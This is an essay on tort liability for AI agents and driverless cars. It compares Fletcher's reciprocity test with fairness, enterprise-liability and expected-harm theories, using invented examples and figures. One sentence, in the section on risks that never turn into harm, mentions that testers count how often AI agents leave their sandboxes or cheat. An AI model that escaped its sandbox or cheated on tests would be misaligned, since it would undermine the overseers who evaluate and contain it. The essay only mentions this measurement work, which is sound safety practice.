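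The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering in a version where the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 for both, so a few very large awards strongly affected the averages. Judges were also about half as likely to award nothing when the taxi drove itself. More than a fifth of this group gave no figure, but among those who gave one, the overall difference was statistically significant.

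Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars. They also consider whether the judges had better reasons for their findings on fault. A human driver may cause an accident through a moment's inattention, whereas a self-driving car's mistake may trace back to engineers who had plenty of time to test the car. Judges may also have expected a machine to be better than a person at avoiding careless pedestrians. The damages are harder to explain this way, because the pedestrian's injuries were identical and the company was liable in both versions.

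Another result supports the suspicion of prejudice. Some of the judges read about a human driver named Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. They assigned 39% of the fault to Brad and 47% to Bonnie, and Bonnie's share was not significantly different from the self-driving taxi's 52%.

The reciprocity test does not support the judges' distinction. Both taxis impose a one-sided risk on the pedestrian, and if their accident rates are similar, it makes little difference who or what is driving. A judge who held only the self-driving taxi's owner strictly liable, because its risk was novel, would treat two equally one-sided risks differently.

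However, the study does not show which of the two figures was wrong. The judges may have been too hard on the machine, or too easy on the human driver because everyone is used to such accidents. A judge can guard against both mistakes by imagining that people had done the same thing at the same rate. If a firm's clerks had made false claims in one of every 20 messages about other companies' debts, few judges would call that an ordinary risk of doing business. They should not call it one when an agent sends the messages.

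## Checking whether one-sidedness is what matters

Suppose a court has chosen the parties, settled on a background and found that an agent imposed far more risk on a bystander than the bystander imposed in return. Fletcher's test then gives the bystander a right to compensation for any harm that follows. But a one-sided risk may matter only because it usually comes with something else, such as carelessness or a profit that the bystander doesn't share. If so, the test will give the wrong answer whenever one is present without the other.

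### Risks that never turn into harm

Hurd denies that a one-sided risk, by itself, wrongs anybody. She imagines someone who walks under a heavy safe hanging over the sidewalk. The safe doesn't fall, and the person never learns it was there. Hurd can't see how this person's life has gone any worse than that of someone who took another street. She counts freedom from harm as a good, but not freedom from an unknown risk that never causes harm, so she thinks there is nothing for a principle of equal security to distribute.

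Fletcher's principle treats exposure to a one-sided risk as a loss in itself. Hurd therefore thinks it requires the scheme described earlier, in which people pay for one-sided risks even if nobody gets hurt. In her phrase, people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". As she reads the principle, a neighbor who brings home an ocelot takes an unfair advantage from that day on, and the advantage ends when the animal mauls a child.

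This would have strange results in the earlier example, where the firm imposed $5 of expected harm a year on each of 100,000 outsiders and each outsider's faulty automation imposed 10 cents in return. The firm would owe each outsider the difference of $4.90, or $490,000 a year in total, even if its agents had harmed nobody. Because payment would depend on the risk borne, which was the same for every outsider, a supplier that lost $50,000 to a false message would get $4.90, the same as a supplier that lost nothing. Hurd considers paying only the people who suffer harm, but replies that this would abandon the idea that the risk itself wrongs them.

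The legal philosopher Jules Coleman once defended a theory with a similar consequence. Hurd quotes his 1987 argument that a wrongful gain "can arise without resulting harm". If justice requires people to give up such gains, they may owe damages to someone they put at risk but did not harm. Coleman later abandoned this theory. According to *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (Keating 2000), his revised account holds that justice in tort consists in repairing wrongful losses, so a victim has no claim without a loss.

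Fletcher might say that a court has to wait for harm because it cannot otherwise detect one-sided risks. Hurd answers that the police stop reckless drivers before they hit anyone. The testing of AI agents supports her, since testers already count how often agents leave their sandboxes or cheat, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

He has a better reply. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes nothing unless the friend defaults, but if that happens, the guarantor owes the money because of the earlier promise. Imposing a one-sided risk could likewise make the operator answerable for certain losses, and the operator would owe money only if one of them occurred. Hurd thinks a requirement of harm fits badly with Fletcher's theory, but liability can coherently depend on both a one-sided risk and harm.

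But if the reply is right that exposure to a risk takes nothing from the bystander until the harm occurs, Fletcher can no longer explain the right to compensation by pointing to security the bystander had already lost. He needs another reason why the one-sidedness of the risk, rather than some other fact about the accident, should determine who pays.

Hurd's argument is also limited to risks that people don't know about, because she counts fear as a harm. Many bystanders do know about agents. A supplier that has heard about false invoices may pay a clerk to check every message. The risk has then made the supplier worse off even if no false invoice ever arrives, though a court might refuse to compensate it for the clerk's wages.

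Hurd concedes that Fletcher's theory explains some decisions that are hard to explain under rival theories. The law holds insane people liable for injuries they cause, although they are not to blame and the threat of damages won't deter them. Fletcher's theory can explain this because they seem to impose risks that other people don't. Her other example is *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), in which a doctor failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer early. The man already had less than an even chance of living another five years, so nobody could show that the mistake had probably killed him. The court allowed liability anyway. Hurd thinks the best explanation is that it was making the defendant pay for the risk of death, and she takes this as a reason to doubt the decision. The patient had also died, so the case is weak support for paying people whom a risk never harmed.

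### Who could have avoided the risk and who gained from it

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, the legal theorist Adam Slavny (2014) argues that nonreciprocity, or one-sidedness, should not be a moral basis for liability. He considers whether its moral importance could rest on fairness, causation or standing (a person's entitlement to complain about what somebody else has done), and finds no convincing reason to care about it. He also argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed.

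An agent case shows why avoidability might matter. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent very rarely sends a bakery the same order twice, despite every sensible check. The bakery knows this happens, and its software has a free setting that rejects duplicates, but nobody has bothered to switch it on. One day the bakery fills a duplicate order and makes $3,000 worth of bread that nobody wants. The bakery imposed no comparable risk on the firm, yet the firm has a good argument that the bakery should bear the loss.

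A defender of Fletcher can accept this by adding a rule that victims who ignore an easy precaution lose some or all of their compensation. But the rule needs a limit, or people would have to arrange their lives around other people's dangerous activities. In *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), sparks from a train burned flax that a company had stacked on its own land near the tracks. The company could have avoided the fire by stacking the flax elsewhere, but the US Supreme Court refused to hold this against it if the railroad had been careless. The rule therefore has to cover only precautions that a victim could fairly be expected to take, and deciding which ones those are requires some prior view of what each party is entitled to.

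In most bystander cases, avoidability and one-sidedness favor the same party. A furniture maker that has never heard of a firm's agent cannot guard against its messages, but the firm can require someone to approve them. To find out whether one-sidedness matters in itself, we need cases where it and the other considerations favor different parties.

### Rival firms with equally reckless agents

Ten online retailers run agents that track one another's prices. All of them know that the agents sometimes knock sites offline, but none limits what its agents may do on a rival's website. Each retailer has a one-in-ten chance every year of losing $1 million this way, and each of the other nine is equally likely to cause the loss. During a sale, Retailer B's agents take down Retailer A's site, and A loses $1 million.

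A and B were imposing equal risks on each other, so under the reciprocity test A recovers nothing. Fletcher accepted this result for two equally bad drivers. Hurd points out that on Fletcher's theory even speeding on California freeways might not count as negligent, because so many people do it that the risks are symmetrical.

This verdict is hard to accept. B could have prevented the outage by limiting its agents, while A could have prevented it only by making its site harder for everybody to use. A was reckless too, but its recklessness did not contribute to the outage, and it would have lost the same sale if its own agents had behaved perfectly. Courts commonly reduce damages when a victim's carelessness contributed to the accident, as when a pedestrian steps into the road without looking, but that doesn't justify penalizing A for a danger that never reached B.

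A's complaint is certainly hypocritical, since A engages in the same conduct, and one defense of the verdict is that A therefore has no standing to complain. But A's hypocrisy does not make B's conduct any better. Although the retailers faced equal risks before the outage, A has lost $1 million and B has lost nothing, and hypocrisy is an odd reason to leave the whole loss with A.

Another defense relies on Fletcher's idea that people who take part in a dangerous activity waive some of their security. We can vary symmetry and consent separately to see which matters more. Suppose A hires B to attack its website and find the weak points. B imposes a one-sided risk on A but owes nothing for the kind of damage A agreed to risk. Now suppose the risks are mutual but there is no agreement, and A dropped its own limits only because its rivals were already undercutting it. A's complaint regains most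 of its force. Agreement seems to explain when the injured party should bear its own loss, and equal risk is at best weak evidence of agreement.

A defender could instead compare B with retailers that run similar agents carefully. B would then exceed the background risk and have to pay, like Fletcher's bad driver. But if all ten retailers are reckless, their recklessness is part of the background risk. To get the right answer, the court would need to know what careful operators do, and it could not learn this by comparing the retailers with each other.

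So a victim of recklessness can have a good claim even when the risk was mutual. The argument doesn't apply to mutual risks that everyone has taken care to reduce. If all ten retailers had limited their agents sensibly and A's site had still failed, it would be much more plausible to say that A had suffered a kind of bad luck it had also exposed others to.

### A careful agent that helps the people it endangers

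A software company runs an agent that repairs security flaws in a free program. The company uses the program, and so do 10,000 small businesses, whose computers install the repairs automatically. None of these businesses has dealt with the company or heard of the agent. Each year, the repairs save each business an average of $200 in losses from break-ins and save the company $500,000. The company tests every repair as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, but about once a year a repair causes an outage that costs a single business $50,000.

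Each business thus faces a one-in-10,000 chance of an outage, or $5 of expected harm a year. The businesses pose no danger to the company, so the risk is small but entirely one-sided. The company knows that repairs sometimes fail, so it can't plead ignorance. Under the reciprocity test, it owes $50,000 to the business that suffers the outage.

The company may object that it made every business safer and so imposed no risk on balance, since it added $5 of risk and removed $200. This argument is stronger than the usual appeal to benefits because Fletcher's principle is about security, which the businesses gained. But burglars created the danger that the agent removed. A court that subtracted that danger from the company's side of the comparison would be counting a benefit, which the test excludes. The argument would also fail if the agent saved the businesses $200 in electricity.

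On Slavny's view, the distribution of benefits counts against making the company pay. The businesses together gain $2 million a year, four times what the company gains. Each business would presumably have wanted the agent to keep running even without a right to compensation, since the businesses stood to gain an average of $195 a year each.

But that argument treats the businesses as a group, and only one of them bore the loss. It gained $200 and lost $50,000, while the other 9,999 kept their savings. Fletcher complained that streetcar passengers prosper at the expense of the person their streetcar hits, and his complaint applies here too, because the benefits to everyone else don't explain why this business should bear the loss.

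We can test this by keeping the risk the same and changing only who gains. Suppose a volunteer runs the same agent at her own expense, doesn't use the program herself, and gains nothing. The businesses face the same danger, yet demanding $50,000 from her seems much harsher than demanding it from the company. Now suppose the company keeps the whole gain and the businesses get only the danger. Their claim then looks stronger than it did in the original case. The risk is equally one-sided in all three cases, so one-sidedness can't explain the difference between them.

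### Gregory Keating on benefits and burdens

Keating's account of fairness does distinguish among these versions. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) begins with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults, but that most cases reaching the courts in his day arose from the ordinary running of railroads and factories. Keating therefore treats many accidents as predictable by-products of a planned activity. He argues that those who benefit from the activity should bear the cost of these accidents, even when nobody was careless.

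This description fits agents well. A firm whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a year can be fairly sure that some tasks will go wrong, though it cannot say which. Those failures are a cost of running the agents, just as electricity is.

Keating thinks reciprocity does little to support this kind of liability. The only example he finds in Fletcher's article is the liability of manufacturers to bystanders their products injure. Keating agrees with Fletcher that liability should depend on what people have done, not on who they are, but argues that his own principle meets this standard. Under that principle, an enterprise, rich or not, owes compensation because it chose an activity that produces both a gain and a characteristic kind of injury.

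The enterprise also doesn't have to make an accounting profit. The group that benefits includes the buyers of a product, who contribute through its price. An operator that loses money on every task while trying to win customers could still be liable, because those customers get a cheap service partly at bystanders' expense.

In the case of the retailers, this principle supports A, because B ran its agents for its own advantage and so cannot leave A with the cost. Keating also considers it unfair for a few participants to bear the burdens of an activity that benefits many. If all ten retailers gain equally from tracking prices, each should bear $100,000 of A's loss. Making B pay the full $1 million has much the same effect in the long run, since each retailer's agents cause about one such loss every ten years.

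The software company is a harder case because its agent benefits both sides. Keating says that, ideally, people should share the burdens of such an activity in proportion to what they gain from it. The company receives a fifth of the total benefit of $2.5 million, so it should bear $10,000 of the $50,000 loss, and the businesses should share the remaining $40,000 at $4 each. A court can't arrange this in a lawsuit between the company and one business. If it has to place the whole loss on one of them, the company is the fairer choice, because the unlucky business received only one part in 12,500 of the benefit.

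Under Keating's principle, as under the reciprocity test, the company must pay. The volunteer would have to pay in full under the reciprocity test, but Keating's principle gives no ground for charging her, because she gains nothing. His account seems better here, although it may leave the unlucky business with nobody to sue unless the program's users set up a fund.

Theorists who think tort law should repair wrongs object that a careful operator has done nothing wrong. As Keating describes their view, an injury from blameless conduct is a misfortune, much like flood damage, and nobody in particular is responsible for it. They would probably make the reckless retailer pay and excuse the careful software company, the reverse of what the reciprocity test requires in both cases. But the comparison with a flood leaves out the fact that the software company chose to run its agent for a gain of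 $500,000 a year.

Comparing a harm with a benefit is a greater difficulty. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, has reservations about Keating's view that the two are morally asymmetrical, and about his justification of strict liability. A court applying the principle would also have to estimate who gains from an agent and by how much. That may be even harder than estimating risks, because the gains can spread through lower prices and free software to people who don't know they benefit. Fletcher at least avoided this problem by leaving benefits out.

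### Cristina Tilley on handing care to a machine

In *Just Strict Liability*, the law professor Cristina Carmody Tilley gives another reason why operators should pay, one that doesn't depend on the size of the risk or how the gains are distributed. She argues that people owe one another human care. Someone who pursues a goal among other people can notice them, predict what they are likely to do and change course before hurting them. Someone who sets off dynamite has given up that ability, because the explosion cannot detect a person in its path or slow down. Tilley therefore considers it a wrong in itself to delegate a task to something that cannot take such care.

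Tilley applies the same reasoning to AI, and her test is whether the machine replaces human judgment or assists it. The Associated Press used a program that misread a Netflix stock split as a fall in the share price and published the story without an editor seeing it. Tilley would apply strict liability in that case. A reporter who used software to analyze court records, but did her own interviews and wrote her own story, would be liable only for carelessness.

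Tilley's theory correctly makes B liable in the retailers' case, while a reciprocity test does not. B handed its dealings with A's website over to agents, and it doesn't matter that A did the same to B. Tilley makes an exception for technologies that the community has accepted, which fall under negligence law. B would be liable even then, because it was reckless. She also warns against inferring acceptance from a technology's spread, since pedestrians, for example, can't avoid driverless cars.

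The software company's liability would depend on whether a person supervises the agent. If the agent publishes repairs on its own, the company has to pay for the outage. If an engineer reviews each repair and can stop it, the company is liable only for carelessness, and it wasn't careless. But if the engineer never catches anything the tests missed, the businesses face the same risk with or without him. The reciprocity test would then give the same result in both cases, even though the company's legal liability differs.

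That is a serious weakness, because an operator could escape strict liability by having an employee click "approve" ten thousand times a month. In Tilley's own example of assisted judgment, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, based on a facial recognition match, and officers seemed to notice the mistake only after he held the photograph of the real shoplifter next to his face. Tilley would ask whether the officers had been careless. She expects that people may come to regard poor supervision of AI as careless, which would deal with the worst cases of automatic approval, but a victim would still have to prove that the supervision had been poor.

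The theory also conflicts with the idea that a judge should treat an agent like a group of people who make the same mistakes at the same rate. Tilley thinks the absence of a person justifies treating them differently. She would keep strict liability for fully driverless cars even if they became safer than human drivers, unless so many people chose them that they counted as common. Her argument is a better reason than prejudice for assigning more fault to the self-driving taxi, although nothing in the study suggests that the judges who did so had it in mind.

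Today's agents may not be much like dynamite, because they can correct some of their mistakes. If the furniture maker replies that it has never dealt with the firm, an office agent can understand the message, see that it has confused two companies and write to the customer to withdraw the accusation, though it may fail to do so. Tilley could answer that understanding a message is not the same as caring about the person who sent it, and that the firm gave up its own chance to care when it delegated the work. But employers give up that chance too, and she is unsure whether hiring a person counts as the same kind of wrong. The more an agent can notice and correct its mistakes, the more its operator resembles an employer, who has to pay for an employee's carelessness but not for an accident that a careful employee would also have had.

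## Comparing the verdict with the expected-harm test

The expected-harm test adds up everyone's gains and losses, regardless of who created the danger. It therefore gives a different result from the reciprocity test when an agent imposes nonreciprocal risks but does more good than harm, or imposes only reciprocal risks but does more harm than good.

### The Hand formula

When judges apply the expected-harm test to a precaution, they often use the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand stated in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Care is due when

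B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, L is the loss that might occur, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. A defendant who omits a precaution that meets this condition is negligent.

The formula applies to each further precaution separately. Shavell imagines a blasting firm that has already put up one safety barrier. A second barrier would also cost $1,000 but would prevent only $500 of expected harm, so the firm should not build it.

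The same reasoning applies to the firm whose agents cause $500,000 of expected harm a year. Suppose having a person approve every message about money would cost $150,000 and prevent half the harm. The firm should do that. Approving all the other messages would cost another $2 million and prevent only another $200,000 of harm, so the firm should let them go out unread. Its agents then still cause $250,000 of expected harm a year. Outsiders bear all of that harm under negligence law, but under the reciprocity test the firm has to pay for it if the remaining risk is still one-sided, even though further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.

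Adding up losses in this way treats many small harms as equal to one large one. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, objects with the example of a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of starting a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. The cars might be worth more than any sum a court would award for the arm, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide. He would count smaller harms only if they are serious enough to be comparable to the gravest one. This objection matters more for an agent that can injure people than for an office agent, whose mistakes mostly cost money.

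### Care and activity level

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, developed the contrast between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. His later article on uncommon activities illustrates it with a driver planning a trip. Driving carefully costs the driver $50 in time and effort, and even then the trip causes $70 of expected harm to other people. He should therefore make the trip only if it is worth more to him than the total cost to society of $120. But under negligence law a careful driver doesn't pay for the $70 of harm, so he will go whenever the trip is worth more than $50 to him. Under strict liability he also pays for the harm, so he will go only if the trip is worth more than $120.

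Operators face the same choice whenever they decide how much work to give their agents. If a firm checks every task as thoroughly as a court could demand and then doubles the number of tasks, the expected harm doubles, even though no single task has become more dangerous.

In principle, a court could find a firm negligent for carrying on an activity at all. Shavell thinks courts seldom do so because they rarely know enough to say how much of an activity is worthwhile. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about AI cases. A developer that releases a model despite a large remaining danger has arguably engaged in too much of an activity, but it can just as naturally be called careless. Judges let drivers take the scenic route because social norms allow it, and Ramakrishnan sees no such norm in favor of releasing dangerous models. He cites Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 English case that if a cricket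 ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all".

He is probably right about a model that is plainly too dangerous to release. A court would find it much harder to identify a service that does slightly more harm than good, because the court would have to know what the service is worth to everyone who benefits from it.

Activity levels also cause trouble when risks are mutual. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers crashes between two driverless cars in which each side loses $25,000. Each crash costs $50,000 in total. If each side bears its own loss, as Fletcher would have it, each treats a crash as costing only $25,000 and travels too many miles. Strict liability doesn't help, because each side then pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000 back. (The farmers' fires were different. Each fire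 harmed only the neighbor, so a farmer who had to pay for the damage faced its full cost.)

So far this agrees with Fletcher, who thought strict liability would achieve little between people who endanger each other equally. But Shavell proposes that each side bear its own loss and also pay the state for the other side's. Each would then face the full $50,000 and have good reason to buy safer cars and travel less. This would make no sense on Fletcher's theory, which treats damages as something one person owes another. Under the expected-harm test, the person who creates the risk should pay, regardless of who receives the money.

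### An agent service with costs and benefits to outsiders

Suppose an agent service earns its operator $200,000 a year and causes outsiders $300,000 of expected harm. One precaution would prevent all of the harm, but it costs $400,000, and nothing cheaper would help. (All of these figures are invented.)

The precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the operator isn't negligent for skipping it. The operator keeps the service running and earns $200,000 a year, while everyone, including the operator, loses a combined $100,000. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $100,000 a year and shut the service down, which is the better result.

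Now suppose the service also gives outsiders $250,000 a year in benefits that they don't pay for, perhaps by repairing free software that thousands of businesses use. The service now produces a net gain of $150,000 a year for everyone combined. But the operator receives none of the extra benefit, so strict liability still makes it shut the service down, and that net gain is lost.

Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government pay the operator a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. In his example, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and gives other people $1,000 of benefits, so the blaster should face a net charge of $4,000. Strict liability alone would charge him too much, and negligence law would charge him nothing. A $1,000 subsidy combined with strict liability gets the figure right. The same remedy works for the agent service:

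| | Operator's result under negligence | Operator's result under strict liability | Result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside benefit | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| $250,000 outside benefit | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | +$150,000 |
| $250,000 outside benefit and an equal subsidy | +$450,000 | +$150,000 | +$150,000 |

The subsidy doesn't change the last column because it only moves money from taxpayers to the operator. With strict liability and the subsidy, the operator's gain equals everyone's combined gain, so it has the right incentive to continue. Shavell concedes that without a subsidy either rule could do better, depending on the sizes of the harm and the outside benefit.

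Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for general-purpose models, which people use in many unpredictable ways. He also points out that even a generous subsidy would not correct a developer's decisions about how its model should handle particular situations. One of his examples is a request for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could help someone attack a third party. If the developer must pay for any attack, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse, however large its overall subsidy.

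Suppose one of the service's tasks is explaining security flaws to anyone who asks. These explanations earn the operator $10,000 a year and save outsiders $60,000, but they also help a few criminals cause $30,000 of harm. The net gain to everyone together is $40,000. If the operator is strictly liable for the harm, it loses $20,000 a year on the task and will switch it off. Receiving $250,000 for the service as a whole won't change that, because the operator gets that money either way. It would keep the task only if the task itself were subsidized, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a specific subsidy.

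He is right about the incentive, but his alternative requires some of the same knowledge. Negligence law protects the explanations only if a court recognizes that they save more than they cost. That is easier than setting subsidies in advance for thousands of kinds of task, since the court examines only those that lead to a lawsuit, but a court's mistake would still discourage the operator. The objection is also weaker where customers pay for most of the benefit. A driverless taxi company collects fares from its passengers, so it needs a subsidy less than a company that repairs software for strangers.

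The reciprocity test gives the same answer in every row of the table. If the risk is one-sided and the operator has no excuse, the operator owes $300,000 a year on average, whether or not outsiders gain anything. Fletcher was willing to have the public subsidize a useful activity whose operators could not afford the damages, so he and Shavell could recommend the same arrangement, Shavell to get the right amount of the activity and Fletcher to make sure victims get paid. Ramakrishnan's point about particular choices counts against both, because any rule that charges for harm without crediting benefits will discourage some useful tasks.

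Negligence law protects those tasks by leaving their cost with the victims. The service is worth running when it produces $250,000 of outside benefits, but some people suffer the $300,000 of harm while others gain. The totals in the last column do not show how the harm and gains are divided.

### Two driverless fleets

The difference between a total and its distribution matters more when the harm is death. Suppose human drivers in a city of one million people kill 100 people a year. A driverless fleet could replace them and cover the same distance, and the city has two to choose from. These figures are also invented:

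| | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fleet one | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Fleet two | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Both fleets cause far fewer deaths in total than human drivers. Fleet two is safer for both occupants and pedestrians. Fleet one saves 55 occupants but kills five more pedestrians than human drivers do, which a city would miss if it looked only at the total in the last column.

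Whether anyone has a complaint about fleet one depends partly on who the pedestrians are. If everyone in the city rides and walks equally often, fleet one cuts each person's yearly risk of death from 100 in a million to 50 in a million, so nobody is worse off in advance. If half the residents only ride and the other half only walk, the riders' risk falls from 120 in a million to 10 in a million, while the walkers' risk rises from 80 to 90. The total risk is the same in both cities, but in the second one the riders become safer by putting the walkers at greater risk.

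The reciprocity test doesn't settle the choice either, because the risk to pedestrians is one-sided under human drivers and under both fleets. The test only gives injured pedestrians a right to compensation in each case. Fletcher didn't propose ranking options by the size of the one-sided risk. Such a ranking would put fleet two first, human drivers second and fleet one last, even though human drivers kill twice as many people as fleet one.

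Having to pay compensation could still affect which fleet an operator runs. If each pedestrian death costs $10 million in damages, an operator owes $450 million a year with fleet one and $300 million with fleet two, so it would spend up to $150 million a year to switch to fleet two. Under the Hand formula, running fleet one is also negligent if switching would cost less than $150 million a year, the value of the 15 lives it would save at $10 million each. But negligence law requires a court to determine whether switching would cost less than that, whereas an operator that pays for every death can work it out for itself.

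The two fleets are hypothetical, so they don't show how real driverless cars perform. To tell which one a real fleet resembles, we would need its rates of death and injury per mile, with pedestrians and cyclists counted separately from occupants, and the same rates for human drivers on similar streets. Shavell cites separate national counts for human driving from the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2015, besides the pedestrians already mentioned, vehicle accidents killed 818 cyclists and injured about 45,000. These totals would have to be divided by the distance driven before they could serve as a benchmark.

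Even good crash records can miss some of the harm. The philosopher Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, imagines a driverless SUV that avoids a stopped car by swerving across the opposite lane. An oncoming truck swerves in response, hits the stopped car and probably kills both people in it. The SUV reaches the far shoulder without touching anything, so a count of its own collisions would leave out this crash.

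### Brian Berkey on fairness in mixed traffic

Berkey writes about the period when driverless cars will share the road with human drivers. He argues that manufacturers should program their cars to spread risk equally among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, "unless there is a morally compelling reason" to do otherwise. In his view, the most important such reason is reducing total harm, which takes priority over equality when the two conflict.

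In one of his cases, a bus on a cliff road swerves into the path of a driverless car with one person inside. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, and the bus will have about a 90% chance of going over the cliff, killing all 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10% chance of dying and a good chance of serious injury, but the bus will almost certainly be safe. Staying in the lane means about 28 expected deaths, compared with fewer than one for hitting the wall. A car programmed always to protect its occupant would stay in the lane.

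Here hitting the wall is both the fairer option and the one with less total expected harm. Berkey thinks the same option will usually meet both standards, because people don't know in advance which vehicle they will be in when something goes wrong. A policy that minimizes total expected harm will therefore tend to spread the risk fairly evenly.

Berkey worries most about what happens if driverless cars are expensive. Wealthier people would ride in them while poorer people kept driving themselves, and cars that put their occupants first would shift danger from the rich to the poor. He accepts that people who choose a safer kind of vehicle might deserve some extra protection if everyone had the same choice, but denies that they deserve it for being able to afford one.

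One objection is that buyers want cars that protect them first and may refuse to buy any others, so everyone might miss out on safer roads. Berkey agrees that selfish driverless cars would be better than none if they made everyone safer, but he doubts that those are the only options. He would forbid any manufacturer to be the first to sell selfish cars, though once one had done so, the others would probably be free to follow. A single firm could therefore release all its competitors from his principle, a weakness that a regulation binding every firm at once would not have.

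Berkey's reasons for treating pedestrians and cyclists differently from motor vehicle occupants are close to Fletcher's. Pedestrians impose no risk on others just by using the road, and cyclists impose little, while vehicle occupants expose others to death and serious injury for their own convenience. Berkey suggests that vehicle occupants should therefore bear a larger share of the risk. It may even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian when that is the only way to save several occupants from very serious harm.

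This is hard to reconcile with giving priority to the total. If minimizing deaths comes first, the city should prefer fleet one to human drivers. If pedestrians have a special claim not to bear other people's risks, the five extra pedestrian deaths count heavily against fleet one, although Berkey doesn't say how heavily. His principle clearly favors fleet two over fleet one, because fleet two is better both in total and for pedestrians.

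Kauppinen gives responsibility a larger role. In his main example, three students racing home from a party leap in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where Sven is walking. Minimizing expected deaths would mean endangering Sven, but Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong because the students, not Sven, created the danger. He concludes that the user of a driverless car, who chose to travel in a dangerous machine, should by default face a higher chance of harm than an innocent outsider.

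Kauppinen's view draws finer distinctions than Fletcher's comparison of risks. The students posed hardly any danger to the truck driver, so the risk to them was one-sided, yet they were responsible for the emergency. But a car has to judge responsibility in a fraction of a second. Kauppinen thinks people are better at this than machines, and counts this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they will often have to deal with human drivers and pedestrians. He would weigh this reason against the lives the cars save.

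### Route-planning software

Engineers have already turned some of these principles into code. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk each path imposes on each person nearby. The risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates harm mainly from speeds, masses, and the angle and place of impact, and it distinguishes people in vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores property damage and personal traits such as age.

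The planner first rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer path is available. It might stay behind a cyclist, for example, instead of overtaking. It then picks the path with the lowest total cost, which includes the car's progress and the passengers' comfort as well as risk. The risk part has four ingredients:

- the average risk to everyone nearby;
- the differences between people's risks;
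- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

A simplified version that uses only the average risk and the gap between people's risks shows the trade-off. Suppose a car with one passenger can take either of two paths near a cyclist. On path A, the passenger's risk is 1 and the cyclist's is 5, measured in millionths. On path B, the risks are 3 and 4. Path A has the lower average, at 3 compared with 3.5, but its gap is 4, compared with 1 on path B. A planner that counts only the average chooses A. If it gives the gap the same weight as the average, A scores 7 and B scores 4.5, so it chooses B for its lower score. It chooses B whenever the gap has more than a sixth of the average's weight.

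Fleet one and fleet two might differ only in the number that decides between the paths. Someone at the manufacturer has to choose that number, and the choice is a moral judgment. With software like this, the manufacturer at least has to write the number down, so a regulator could inspect it before anyone gets hurt.

The discount for responsibility comes closest to the reciprocity test, because Geisslinger and colleagues base it on how much risk each person brings to traffic. But they use it to give less protection to people who behave dangerously, whereas Fletcher compared risks to decide who should receive compensation. They keep the discount below 100%, because at 100% the car would give no weight to that person's safety.

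The choice of whose risk to minimize also affects how a car drives. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimize risk from the viewpoint of any single road user or of all of them together. The risk to others generally differed from the risk to the car itself, so minimizing the car's own risk doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. When the planner minimized risk for everyone together, the car drove assertively if others saw little risk from it and conservatively if they would have found its movements hard to predict.

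### Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's argument against fairness

Suppose path B is blocked, and the only alternative to path A is path C, on which the passenger and the cyclist each face a risk of 6. On path A, their risks were 1 and 5. If the planner gives the average risk and the gap between the two risks equal weight, path A scores 7 (3 plus 4) and path C scores 6 (6 plus 0). The planner therefore chooses path C, even though it is more dangerous for both people.

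Shavell and Louis Kaplow, his colleague at Harvard, argue that any rule can go wrong in this way if it gives fairness weight apart from how well off people are. Two policies might leave everybody equally well off while a principle of fairness favors one of them. If the other policy is then changed to make everyone slightly better off, and the improvement is small enough, the principle will still favor the first policy, although everyone would do better under the second. The farmers who burn their fields are an example, since Fletcher's theory denies them strict liability even when strict liability would save each of them $400 a year.

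One reply is to let fairness choose only among options that are not worse for everyone than some alternative. A planner following this rule would reject path C before comparing the gaps. Berkey similarly avoids the problem by putting harm reduction ahead of equality. Kaplow and Shavell's argument works only if fairness can outweigh a small gain to everybody, and a defender of fairness loses little by giving up that claim, since it is hard to see whom path C would be fair to.

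The argument also has less force when some people gain and others lose. In the city where half the people only walk, replacing human drivers with fleet one would harm the walkers, so anyone defending the change has to argue that the riders' gains outweigh the walkers' losses, not that everyone benefits. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough. Most disputes between operators and bystanders are like this, because making the operator pay benefits the bystander at the operator's expense.

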